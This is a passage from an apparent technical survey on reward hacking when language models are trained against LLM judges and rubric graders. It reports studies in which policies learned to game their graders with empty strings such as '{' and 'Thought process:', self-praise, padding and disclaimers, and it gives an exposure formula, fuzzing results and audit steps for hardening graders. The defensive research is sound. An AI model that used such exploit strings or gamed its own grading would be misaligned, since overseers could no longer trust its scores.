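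Once hacking began, most features spread quickly, but the three-part layout did not. The policy had trouble producing it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time but the layout only 66% of the time. A larger bonus didn't make the layout spread faster. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

Self-praise started late but did the most damage. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7, a policy trained without the added bias scored 33.3, and the self-praising policy scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1, in the same order. Because the bonus was artificial and large, these runs show how a policy takes up a bias but are little evidence of how often real judges have one.

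### Flaws in the judge and flaws in the criteria

Grading with a rubric can fail because of the judge or because of the criteria. Suppose a criterion requires the response to recommend stopping a drug and to explain why. If the judge gives credit to a response with no explanation, the judge has made a mistake. If a response meets every criterion but also recommends a dangerous dose, the judge may have applied the rubric correctly, because none of the criteria cover the dose.

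Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. For most of their data, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed the reference panel.

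To find flaws in the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated every 25 steps the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points when larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions against the weak judge.

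For 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the response met only part of the criterion. For 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had left unstated, and for 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

To find flaws in the criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those from the untrained model. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

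The prompt for judging without a rubric may have widened this gap, because it included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice.

The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

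*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why a policy would learn to meet the easy criteria first. If a reminder to drink water earns as much as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, the reminder is the easier way to gain reward. The paper tested this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Rewording an answer changed the reward by only about one point. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, but naming only the general topic added nothing.

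The medical policy from Mahmoud and colleagues fits this account. A policy can paste safety disclaimers into almost any answer, and the share of disclaimer criteria that this one met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share it met of criteria requiring a specific factual statement rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

The same policy also did less harm on HealthBench, where criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. Its overall quality fell by 0.24 points there, and judgements with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of prompts that had a clear winner, compared with 27.8% on the original questions. Both the prompts and the rubrics differ, so this comparison can't prove that the balance of criteria is the cause.

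A stronger judge helps with both kinds of flaw, but much less with flaws in the criteria. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. To remove the rest of the drop, a team would probably have to change the rubric so that false claims and padding lower the policy's reward.

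## Testing the judge and the starting policy before training

Which string a policy will exploit depends on which strings the judge wrongly accepts and how often the policy writes each of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore test the judge and the starting policy together to predict which exploit the policy will find first.

### Exposure

The prediction depends on exposure, the average number of rewarded exploits in a training step. If a policy writes N responses per step and a share p of them follow some pattern, a step contains N × p such responses on average. If the judge accepts a share f of those, the exposure is

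$$E = N \times p \times f$$

where p is the pattern's propensity and f is its false-positive rate.

In a run with 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1 (256 × 0.04 × 0.6), while one that makes up 0.3% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7 (256 × 0.003 × 0.9). The second pattern reveals a worse flaw in the judge, but the policy collects rewards for the first about nine times as fast.

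Each reward makes the pattern a little more common. Suppose a pattern takes over once the policy has collected 300 rewards for it. At 6.1 rewards per step this takes about 49 steps, and at 0.7 it takes about 430. So the pattern with the highest exposure should take over first, and the time it needs should be roughly proportional to one over its exposure. (Rewards actually arrive faster as the pattern spreads, so both figures are too high.)

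Multiplying p by f assumes that the policy doesn't write the pattern mainly on problems where the judge rejects it. The assumption held in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where acceptance rates in the first ten training steps stayed close to those measured before training.

### Planting exploits at known rates

Lyu and colleagues could not test the idea on their policy as it was, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct matched any of the 14 patterns they were looking for. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03.

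They made the exploit strings more common by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of the answers replaced by the strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every string had each percentage once. A string's false-positive rate with a given judge was the same in all three versions, so any difference in what the policy exploited had to come from the percentages. Without this step, the effect of a string's frequency could be hard to separate from the effect of its false-positive rate, because a judge may be most lenient towards the formats that policies already favour.

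The researchers then measured both factors:

- For propensity, they sampled each fine-tuned policy 16 times on 250 problems, 4,000 responses in all, and counted the patterns with rule-based detectors.
- For the false-positive rate, they used their test on 471 problems, with the same prompt and settings as in training.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four trained all three versions of the policy, separately on hard and easy problems (24 runs). The other three, held out to test whether the method transferred, trained the three versions on hard problems only (9 runs). The last 3 runs were controls without planted strings.

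Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when, in two consecutive tests, the rate of wrong but accepted responses with that pattern was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start.

### Which exploit came first

Twelve of the 36 runs led to exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

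False-positive rates alone are still useful. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, Lyu and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen exploited pattern scored higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one on each measure. The result was 97.4% for exposure, 93.7% for the false-positive rate, 84.7% for propensity and 37.9% for the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, where chance would give 50%. A team that knows only the false-positive rates can tell fairly well which patterns are dangerous, but it will often be wrong about which comes first.

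The main runs have two weaknesses. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, and exploit strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a real dataset would contain. Lyu and colleagues addressed both with six more runs, each from its own starting policy. They planted only two patterns in each policy, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples in total. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

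| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | First, at step 60 |
| | Claim with empty explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | First, at step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Later, at step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim with empty explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | First, at step 60 |
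| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in four of those runs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the other two. Exposure also predicted the first exploit in three of four further runs in which a rule blocked one pattern.

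### When exploitation begins

The timing also came close to the simple account. Across the 12 first exploits in the main runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly

$$t \approx \frac{280}{E^{1.03}}$$

which is almost exactly one over exposure. For the pattern in the worked example with an exposure of 6.1, this gives step 43. The formula is approximate, and Lyu and colleagues attached a 90% window to each prediction that ran from about half the predicted step to about twice. All six runs with two planted patterns fell inside their windows, though exploitation always began earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

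No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to take over in any run. Of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted strings, 13 had a pattern at or above that level. Exploitation occurred in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other 8. The threshold probably depends on run length, which was 300 steps. By the formula, a pattern with an exposure of 0.7 would take over at around step 410.

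Other experiments also suggest that rare exploits spread slowly but are not safe to ignore. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training, asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Steps until half of the stories had it |
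|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but the time wasn't inversely proportional to frequency. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start but spread only about four times as fast. The learning rate was also 100 times the one Lyu and colleagues used. A team can expect exploits that are more common at the start to take over sooner, but it can't rely on the formula's step counts in a different training set-up.

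### Why hard prompts are more dangerous

Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by how often the policy solved them before fine-tuning. The policy had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. For each of the first four judges and each version of the policy, they could compare a run on hard problems with a run on easy ones. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems in 7 of these 12 pairs, but never on the easy ones, even with exposures as high as 9.4.

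The judges were equally lenient on hard and easy problems, accepting 14.7% of exploit responses in each set. The difference comes from how GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones. An accepted response, exploit or not, therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, about 2.6 times the 0.7 to 0.8 it had on easy ones.

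That ratio leaves out the exploits that the judge rejects, which lower a pattern's average. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses, an accepted response gets an advantage proportional to 1 − q and a rejected one gets −q, both divided by the standard deviation. For a pattern that the judge accepts with probability f, the average is

$$\frac{f(1-q) - (1-f)q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

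The policy gains from a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than an average response. Suppose the judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time (f = 60%). On hard problems, where it accepts 20% of all responses (q = 20%), the exploit's average advantage is 1.0. On easy problems, where q is 64%, the average advantage is about −0.08, so training slowly discourages the exploit even though the judge usually accepts it.

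Multiplying this average by propensity gives a score that accounts for difficulty. This score also ranked the first exploit highest in all 18 runs with exploitation (the 12 main runs and the 6 with two planted patterns). It separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (99.3% vs. 97.4%), mainly because it correctly gave low scores to common exploits on easy problems. The hard and easy sets came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between them.

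Policies can exploit some kinds of reward quickly even when the task is easy. Prime Intellect also asked its model to follow writing rules while secretly rewarding the word "silver". The word spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the model had to satisfy every rule at once and almost never could. It took 47 to 51 steps when the task was so easy that the model always got full marks, and 58 to 77 steps when the model could still improve gradually.

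The two results are consistent because their reward formulas differ. Prime Intellect added the bonus for "silver" to the task score, so a perfect answer with the word scored higher than a perfect answer without it. With a judge that gives only 0 or 1, an exploit can at best tie with a correct answer. Easy prompts may therefore offer less protection with rubrics, where a response can earn extra points for style.

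The order of the prompts also matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes. Hacking became dominant earlier when problems ran from easy to hard than with many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with an exploit the policy has already found.

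### How a second exploit can take over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In four runs, the policy first exploited whichever of the two planted patterns had the lower false-positive rate. In three of those runs, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300, even though the later patterns had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46.

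The formula for the average advantage explains how one exploit can replace another. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B shown above, the judge accepted "{" 69% of the time, "Thought process:" 86% of the time and the policy's responses overall about 21% of the time. Both patterns were accepted more often than average at first, and "{" spread first because the policy wrote it almost four times as often. As "{" made up more of each group, the average acceptance rate q rose towards 69%. Another "{" was then no better than average, but "Thought process:" was still better. It became an exploit at step 50 and eventually replaced "{".

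A second exploit can replace the first only if the policy keeps sampling it. In one run, the claim with an empty explanation had a higher false-positive rate than the first exploit, but the policy had stopped producing it, so the first exploit remained. In all six runs where a second exploit appeared, the judge accepted it more often than the first. Patterns with high false-positive rates therefore need monitoring even if the policy rarely samples them.

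### Why the fine-tuned judge failed and the original did not

Exposure can also explain why Huang and colleagues saw their policy exploit the judge they had fine-tuned but not the original model.

Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both judges, so the propensities were the same for both and only the false-positive rates differed. The exposure of "{" was almost five times as high with the fine-tuned judge as with the original. On hard problems, all three policies had a pattern with an exposure above 1.92 with the fine-tuned judge, but only one did with the original. The policy exploited its judge in only those four runs.

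The original judge accepts "{" only 13% of the time, which may be too rarely for it to spread. If the judge accepts more than 13% of a policy's ordinary responses, "{" earns less than the average response and training discourages it. Huang and colleagues used a larger policy and didn't report how often it wrote "{" before training, so this explanation fits their result but can't be confirmed for their runs.

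### Limits of the prediction

The direct evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns that other researchers had already published, and a larger policy may find exploits that aren't on the list.

The planted strings are the most artificial part of the experiment. None of the three control runs led to exploitation, so the experiment shows how training selects among exploits the policy already produces, but not how those exploits first arise. In runs by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, larger policies developed exploits without planted strings.

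Sampling can also miss rare patterns. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 responses, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, so in a run with 256 responses per step its exposure is probably at or below 0.19. That is low for a run of 300 steps but offers little reassurance for a run of several thousand.

EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate how often such rare exploits occur by importance sampling. It started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, counted the exploits, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. One reason is that most early exploits looked accidental and followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the planted text led the model into a different kind of reasoning from the kind that usually preceded them. The trend in the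 estimates identified which exploits would emerge, but the test was easy because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other data. The study also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

Exposure can't predict how much damage an exploit will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on decimal arithmetic with an exact checker they had altered to accept any response containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and its true reward levelled off below that of normal training. When the keyword was "python", the policy began writing code-like text with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after normal training.

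Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, their term for the average advantage that responses with the keyword would get from an exact checker. If it is negative, rewarding the keyword also rewards bad solutions. In tests with many short phrases, some of the rarer ones with a negative conditional advantage faded during training even though the altered checker always accepted them, which exposure alone would not have predicted.

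Exposure is also meant for ranking patterns within one run. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a policy that hacked more often at the start sometimes took much longer before half of its responses were hacks. Learning rate, prompt order and the number of responses per prompt all changed the timing. More responses per prompt made hacking happen earlier, probably because the policy sampled a rare exploit sooner.

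To compare set-ups, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few low-compute runs how rewards for one response change the policy's behaviour on other prompts. Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median step at which hacking would dominate in a 4-billion-parameter model, with an error of 11.3%. Estimating that step from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%, because the timing varies so much between runs. But the simulator needs reference runs in which hacking occurs and a detector for it.

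### Fuzzing the code that checks answers

Many training runs also use ordinary code to extract answers, compare them or check their format, and a policy can exploit bugs in that code too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software with many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray's program generates responses that are wrong in known ways, such as a right number followed by a different final answer, and runs each one through a lenient and a strict version of a checker. If only the lenient version accepts a wrong response, the team has found a specific bug to fix.

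Ray planted typical bugs in checkers for arithmetic, for tool calls written in the data format JSON, and for short programs. The lenient versions accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong responses, and the strict ones accepted none. Since the bugs were deliberate, these rates don't describe real checkers. The more useful result is how much each fix helped:

| Checker | Wrong responses accepted as each fix was added |
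|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% at first; 23% after requiring a marked final answer; still 23% after rejecting contradictory answers; 0% after comparing numbers exactly |
| Tool calls | 87% at first; 75% after checking the tool's name; 37% after checking the values; 25% after rejecting extra fields; 12% after rejecting duplicate fields; 0% after allowing nothing but the JSON object |
| Programs | 55% at first; 26% after ignoring printed text; 0% after adding hidden tests |

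Ray also ran the test on existing tools. Math-Verify, a widely used maths checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the correct number without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and all 40 correct responses, but it could read only 76% of the 100 responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A third tool, for JSON, rejected everything because it couldn't parse any of the test cases. A false-positive rate of zero is therefore meaningless unless the team also checks how many responses the tool could read.

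Fuzzing can find new exploits, whereas Lyu and colleagues started from a fixed list. Ray's program altered responses that had already fooled a lenient checker, and after one round every new response fooled it too. However, fuzzing doesn't measure how likely a policy is to use an exploit. Ray's search found an exploit within four attempts in each of 200 trials with the arithmetic and tool-call checkers, but it drew on a small pool of ready-made responses that a real policy might almost never write.

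Fuzzing should cover correct answers as well. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites the reference answer, sometimes keeping its meaning and sometimes changing it. The verifier should accept the first kind of rewrite and reject the second, so nobody has to grade the results by hand. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

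Some of the bugs that fuzzing finds will do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies on the same short programming tasks with either the original tests or a stricter set. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out tasks, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps. The policy had apparently found no general way to trigger false positives. Sampling 16 programs per task before training was enough to predict where the tests would accept wrong code.

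### Steps for an audit

Lyu and colleagues' audits took about 12 hours on a small data-centre GPU, while a single main training run took almost 5 hours on a much larger one. A similar audit could go as follows:

1. Fix the whole grading set-up, including the judge's prompt, its settings and the code that extracts the answer. If any of these change later, repeat the measurements.
2. Fuzz the code, with both wrong responses and correct ones in unusual formats. Fix the bugs before testing the judge.
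3. List the possible exploits. Start with published strings, then add altered versions of any that work.
4. Submit each exact string to the judge on several hundred problems and record its false-positive rate.
5. Sample several thousand responses from the starting policy on the actual training prompts, and count how often each pattern occurs. Read a sample of the wrong responses that the judge accepts, since these may contain exploits missing from the list.
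6. Record the share of all these responses that the judge accepts, separately for easy and hard prompts.
7. For each pattern, calculate the exposure and the average advantage. A pattern with high exposure that the judge accepts more often than an average response is the likeliest first exploit.
8. Compare the exposures with the planned length of the run. The threshold of 1.92 applies to one small policy over 300 steps, so a team with a different set-up needs short pilot runs to find its own.
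9. Fix or block the most dangerous patterns, then calculate the ranking again, because the next pattern on the list may take over.
10. Keep detectors running for every pattern with a high false-positive rate, including those the policy hardly ever produces at the start.

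## Choosing what the judge reads and what it may return

A team can often make a judge harder to fool without retraining it. With the prompt and a few lines of code, the team controls which parts of a response the judge reads, whether it also reads the question, and how much it may write before its verdict. Each of these choices can change how often the judge accepts empty answers.

### The whole response or only the final answer

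Zhao and colleagues gave their general-purpose judges the policy's entire response and told them to compare only its final answer with the reference. Lyu and colleagues used code to extract the final answer first, which keeps most of the policy's text away from the judge. For example, the headings and "Key context" sections that misled GPT-4o in *When the Judge Gets Played* would not reach a judge that receives only a short answer.

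A judge that doesn't read the reasoning can't notice when it is bad but the answer is correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) lists noticing this among the advantages of a judge over a rule-based checker. It can't have mattered much on problems with easily checked answers, though, because a policy trained with a judge that read whole solutions averaged 40.9% on five maths competitions, compared with 39.6% for one trained with the checker.

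Extraction code also needs a rule for responses with no recognisable final answer. Lyu and colleagues extracted the contents of the last non-empty box, the LaTeX command with which policies mark their final answer. If there was no box, the code sent the judge the last 1,000 characters of the response. A response that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:" has no box and is far shorter than 1,000 characters, so the judge received it whole. This suited the experiment because the judge received each string exactly as it had in the audit. In an ordinary training run, the same fallback would pass every empty answer to the judge.

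The safer rule is to give responses without a boxed answer a reward of zero, without calling the judge. Lyu and colleagues' hidden checker read only boxed answers, so its errors show roughly how often this rule would reject correct answers. All five of its disagreements with the manual check were correct answers without a box. Weighted by how common each type of response was, these disagreements came to 0.3%. The figure would be higher for a policy that often omits the box.

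Extraction doesn't help when the extracted answer is itself empty of content. In Huang and colleagues' collapsed run, the slot for the extracted answer in the judge's prompt contained "{". Having the judge extract the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade maths, is prompted to copy out the student's boxed answer before comparing. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it still accepted "Thought process:", which has no box, on 39% of MATH problems.

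### With or without the question

The table compares Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt with their two variations, one that leaves out the question and one that lets the judge reason and vote. The figures are average false-positive rates, in per cent, on the ten empty strings for Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote |
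|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject exams | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 34.6 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 23.9 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

Leaving the question out of the judge's input lowered the average acceptance rate in all ten comparisons, often to nearly zero. Some individual strings still fooled the judge. On MATH, the smaller judge accepted "Solution" 22% of the time without the question, compared with 31% with it.

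Telling the judge not to solve the problem is a weak substitute for restricting what it reads or returns. General-Verifier's prompt includes the question and tells the model not to solve it, only to check whether the two answers are equivalent. The model still accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 55% of MATH problems.

Removing the question may also help less when the judge reasons before its verdict. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 12% of MATH problems when Zhao and colleagues required a bare YES or NO, but on 86% of problems when Lyu and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens of output. The two studies also used different problems and prompt wording, so the extra output may not fully explain the gap.

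A judge sometimes needs the question to compare an answer with the reference. If the reference is "B" and the response gives the text of option B, the judge needs the list of options to see that they match. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the question out for maths and being careful elsewhere. They measured only false positives for the prompt without the question, so a team that adopts it should also check how many correct answers the judge now rejects.

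### Reasoning, voting and single labels

Reasoning and voting gave mixed results. They raised Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate on every benchmark, but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's on three and raised it on two. The Llama judges mostly improved. Llama-3-8B's average false-positive rate fell from 86% to 43% on MATH and from 82% to 8% on AIME, although Llama-3-70B's rose from 83% to 97% on GSM8K. *Generative Verifiers* had found both techniques helpful, but its judges had no reference answer and had to check the solution itself.

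Zhao and colleagues changed both things at once, so their results can't separate reasoning from voting. The effect of voting alone is easy to calculate if the attempts are independent. When a judge accepts a certain wrong answer with probability p on each attempt, a majority of five accepts it with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

Voting lowers a 30% chance of acceptance to 16% and raises a 70% chance to 84%. It therefore makes occasional mistakes rarer but frequent ones even more frequent, and a policy learns to exploit the frequent ones. Real attempts are less independent than these figures assume, which weakens the effect in both directions.

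Discriminative verifiers such as xVerify are at the other extreme and return only a label. *xVerify* (2025) collected long solutions that reasoning models had written to difficult questions, had GPT-4o and human annotators label them in several rounds, and trained models of various sizes on the labelled solutions.

xVerify doesn't resist empty answers simply by rejecting everything. On answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, Huang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78 for the 3-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.73 and 0.62 for the judge they had fine-tuned themselves. Lyu and colleagues used the half-billion version, which accepted none of their 14 strings on more than 0.4% of problems. None of their six runs with it led to exploitation. The prompt for this version includes the question, so a judge can see the question and still be hard to fool.

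Zhao and colleagues' results for four set-ups suggest that a single label works best when the judge is also trained on graded answers. Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Su, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers for *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. The table shows percentage false-positive rates across all ten strings and five benchmarks.

| Judge | Trained to grade | Output | Average | Highest single rate |
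|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | Label only | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | Reasoning, five votes | 40.4 | 91.3 |
| General-Verifier | Yes | Reasoning | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | Yes | Label only | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and General-Verifier is a smaller model. But the only judge in it with both properties has by far the lowest rates. xVerify also has both properties.

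Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify-3B in a training run. At all seven reported checkpoints, between steps 50 and 550, the training reward was within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o's grades, and the gap did not grow. The policy's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% to 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for the best policy trained with the rule-based checker alone and 20.4% with the original 1.5B judge.

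This is the most direct evidence for discriminative verifiers, but it comes from a single run that ended only about 100 steps after the point where the fine-tuned judge had failed. The AIME score also varied a lot (18.6% at step 300 and 16.2% at step 400), so the small lead over the original judge means little.

Whatever form the verdict takes, code has to find it in the judge's output. Lyu and colleagues used the last verdict in the output, which is a sensible default because a reasoning judge may copy a ready-made verdict from the response it is grading before giving its own. They also sensibly counted unreadable output as a rejection, since a policy shouldn't gain anything by confusing the judge until it fails to reach a verdict.

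### Larger and smaller judges

The two large tests of empty answers seem to give conflicting results on whether larger judges are easier to fool. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B was much easier to fool than Qwen2.5-7B. In Huang and colleagues' test, the average rate at which Qwen2.5 was fooled fell from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.7% at 7 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion.

The different prompts probably explain much of this. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, as Huang and colleagues had done, the larger judge did at least as well as the smaller one on all three maths benchmarks. This fits the suggestion that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves. But even without the question, the larger judge was still much easier to fool on the two general benchmarks, so size isn't a reliable defence there.

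An individual weakness can also appear at one model size and be absent at smaller and larger ones. Qwen2.5-32B accepted a claim with an empty explanation 16.6% of the time, while the 14B and 72B versions never did. Specialised training can matter more than size. Qwen2.5-Math-72B averaged 12.0%, ten times the rate of the general 72B model.

A small judge can also fail because the answers are too hard to compare. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders on two datasets. The answers in DeepScaleR are mostly short numbers, while those in the Principia Collection are equations, matrices and similar objects. The table gives the policy's average percentage score over a set of maths and science benchmarks, which was 13.3% before training.

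| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of grader hardly mattered for short answers, but only the large judge helped much with complex ones. There, General-Verifier left the policy worse than it started, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, which looks more like a collapse than slow learning. Aggarwal and colleagues blame errors in judging equivalence. An exploit is also possible, given how often General-Verifier accepts "Thought process:", but they don't report what the policy's responses looked like.

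A reference answer reduces the benefit of a large judge. In a second experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems whose answers rules can't check. Without reference answers, replacing a judge the same size as the policy with Qwen3-32B raised the policy's average score on five maths competitions from 38.8% to 41.9%. With reference answers, the same change raised it only from 40.7% to 41.2%. A larger judge wasn't always better even without references, since training with a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 35.7%, lower than with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

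These results measure how well the policies learned, not how often the judges accept empty strings, so a team that picks a larger judge for difficult answers still has to test it for exploits. GPT-OSS-120B may need less compute than its size suggests, because it uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token.

### A rule first, then the judge

Huang and colleagues' training runs used a hybrid. A rule-based checker graded every response, and the judge saw only those that the checker had rejected. A response earned the reward if either accepted it:

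$$r = \max(r_{\text{rule}}, r_{\text{judge}})$$

This order works well with a small judge. On answers to DeepScaleR problems, the checker alone accepted 93.5% of the correct ones, and the original 1.5B judge alone accepted only 77.4%, partly because it overthought easy cases. Together they accepted 96.8%. Training with the hybrid scored 2.3 points higher than training with the checker alone, but took 25.7% longer. With General-Verifier as the judge, the hybrid also beat the checker on a second maths dataset (60.6% versus 58.7%) and on science questions (45.0% versus 41.4%).

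The hybrid does not reduce false positives on empty answers such as "{". No checker will match "{" with a reference answer of 0.3, so r_rule is zero and the reward depends entirely on the judge. The policy learned to answer "{" in a run that used this hybrid.

The checker also accepts most of the easy correct answers, so the judge is left with harder cases, on which it is less reliable. When the fine-tuned judge graded all answers to DeepScaleR problems, 97.7% of those it accepted were correct. When it graded only the answers that the checker had not accepted, 69% of those it accepted were correct. A team that uses a hybrid should measure its judge on the answers that the checker does not accept.

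To block empty answers, the code needs a format check that rejects any response without an answer, whatever the judge returns. An equivalence checker would be unsuitable because it would also reject the correct answers that the judge was added to accept.

When rules can parse nearly all the answers, the simplest option is to leave the judge out. On DeepScaleR, doing so lowered scores by about two points in both Huang and colleagues' runs and Aggarwal and colleagues' comparison. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they are accurate, and adding a discriminative verifier as the judge where rules reject too many correct answers.

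### A shorter grading prompt

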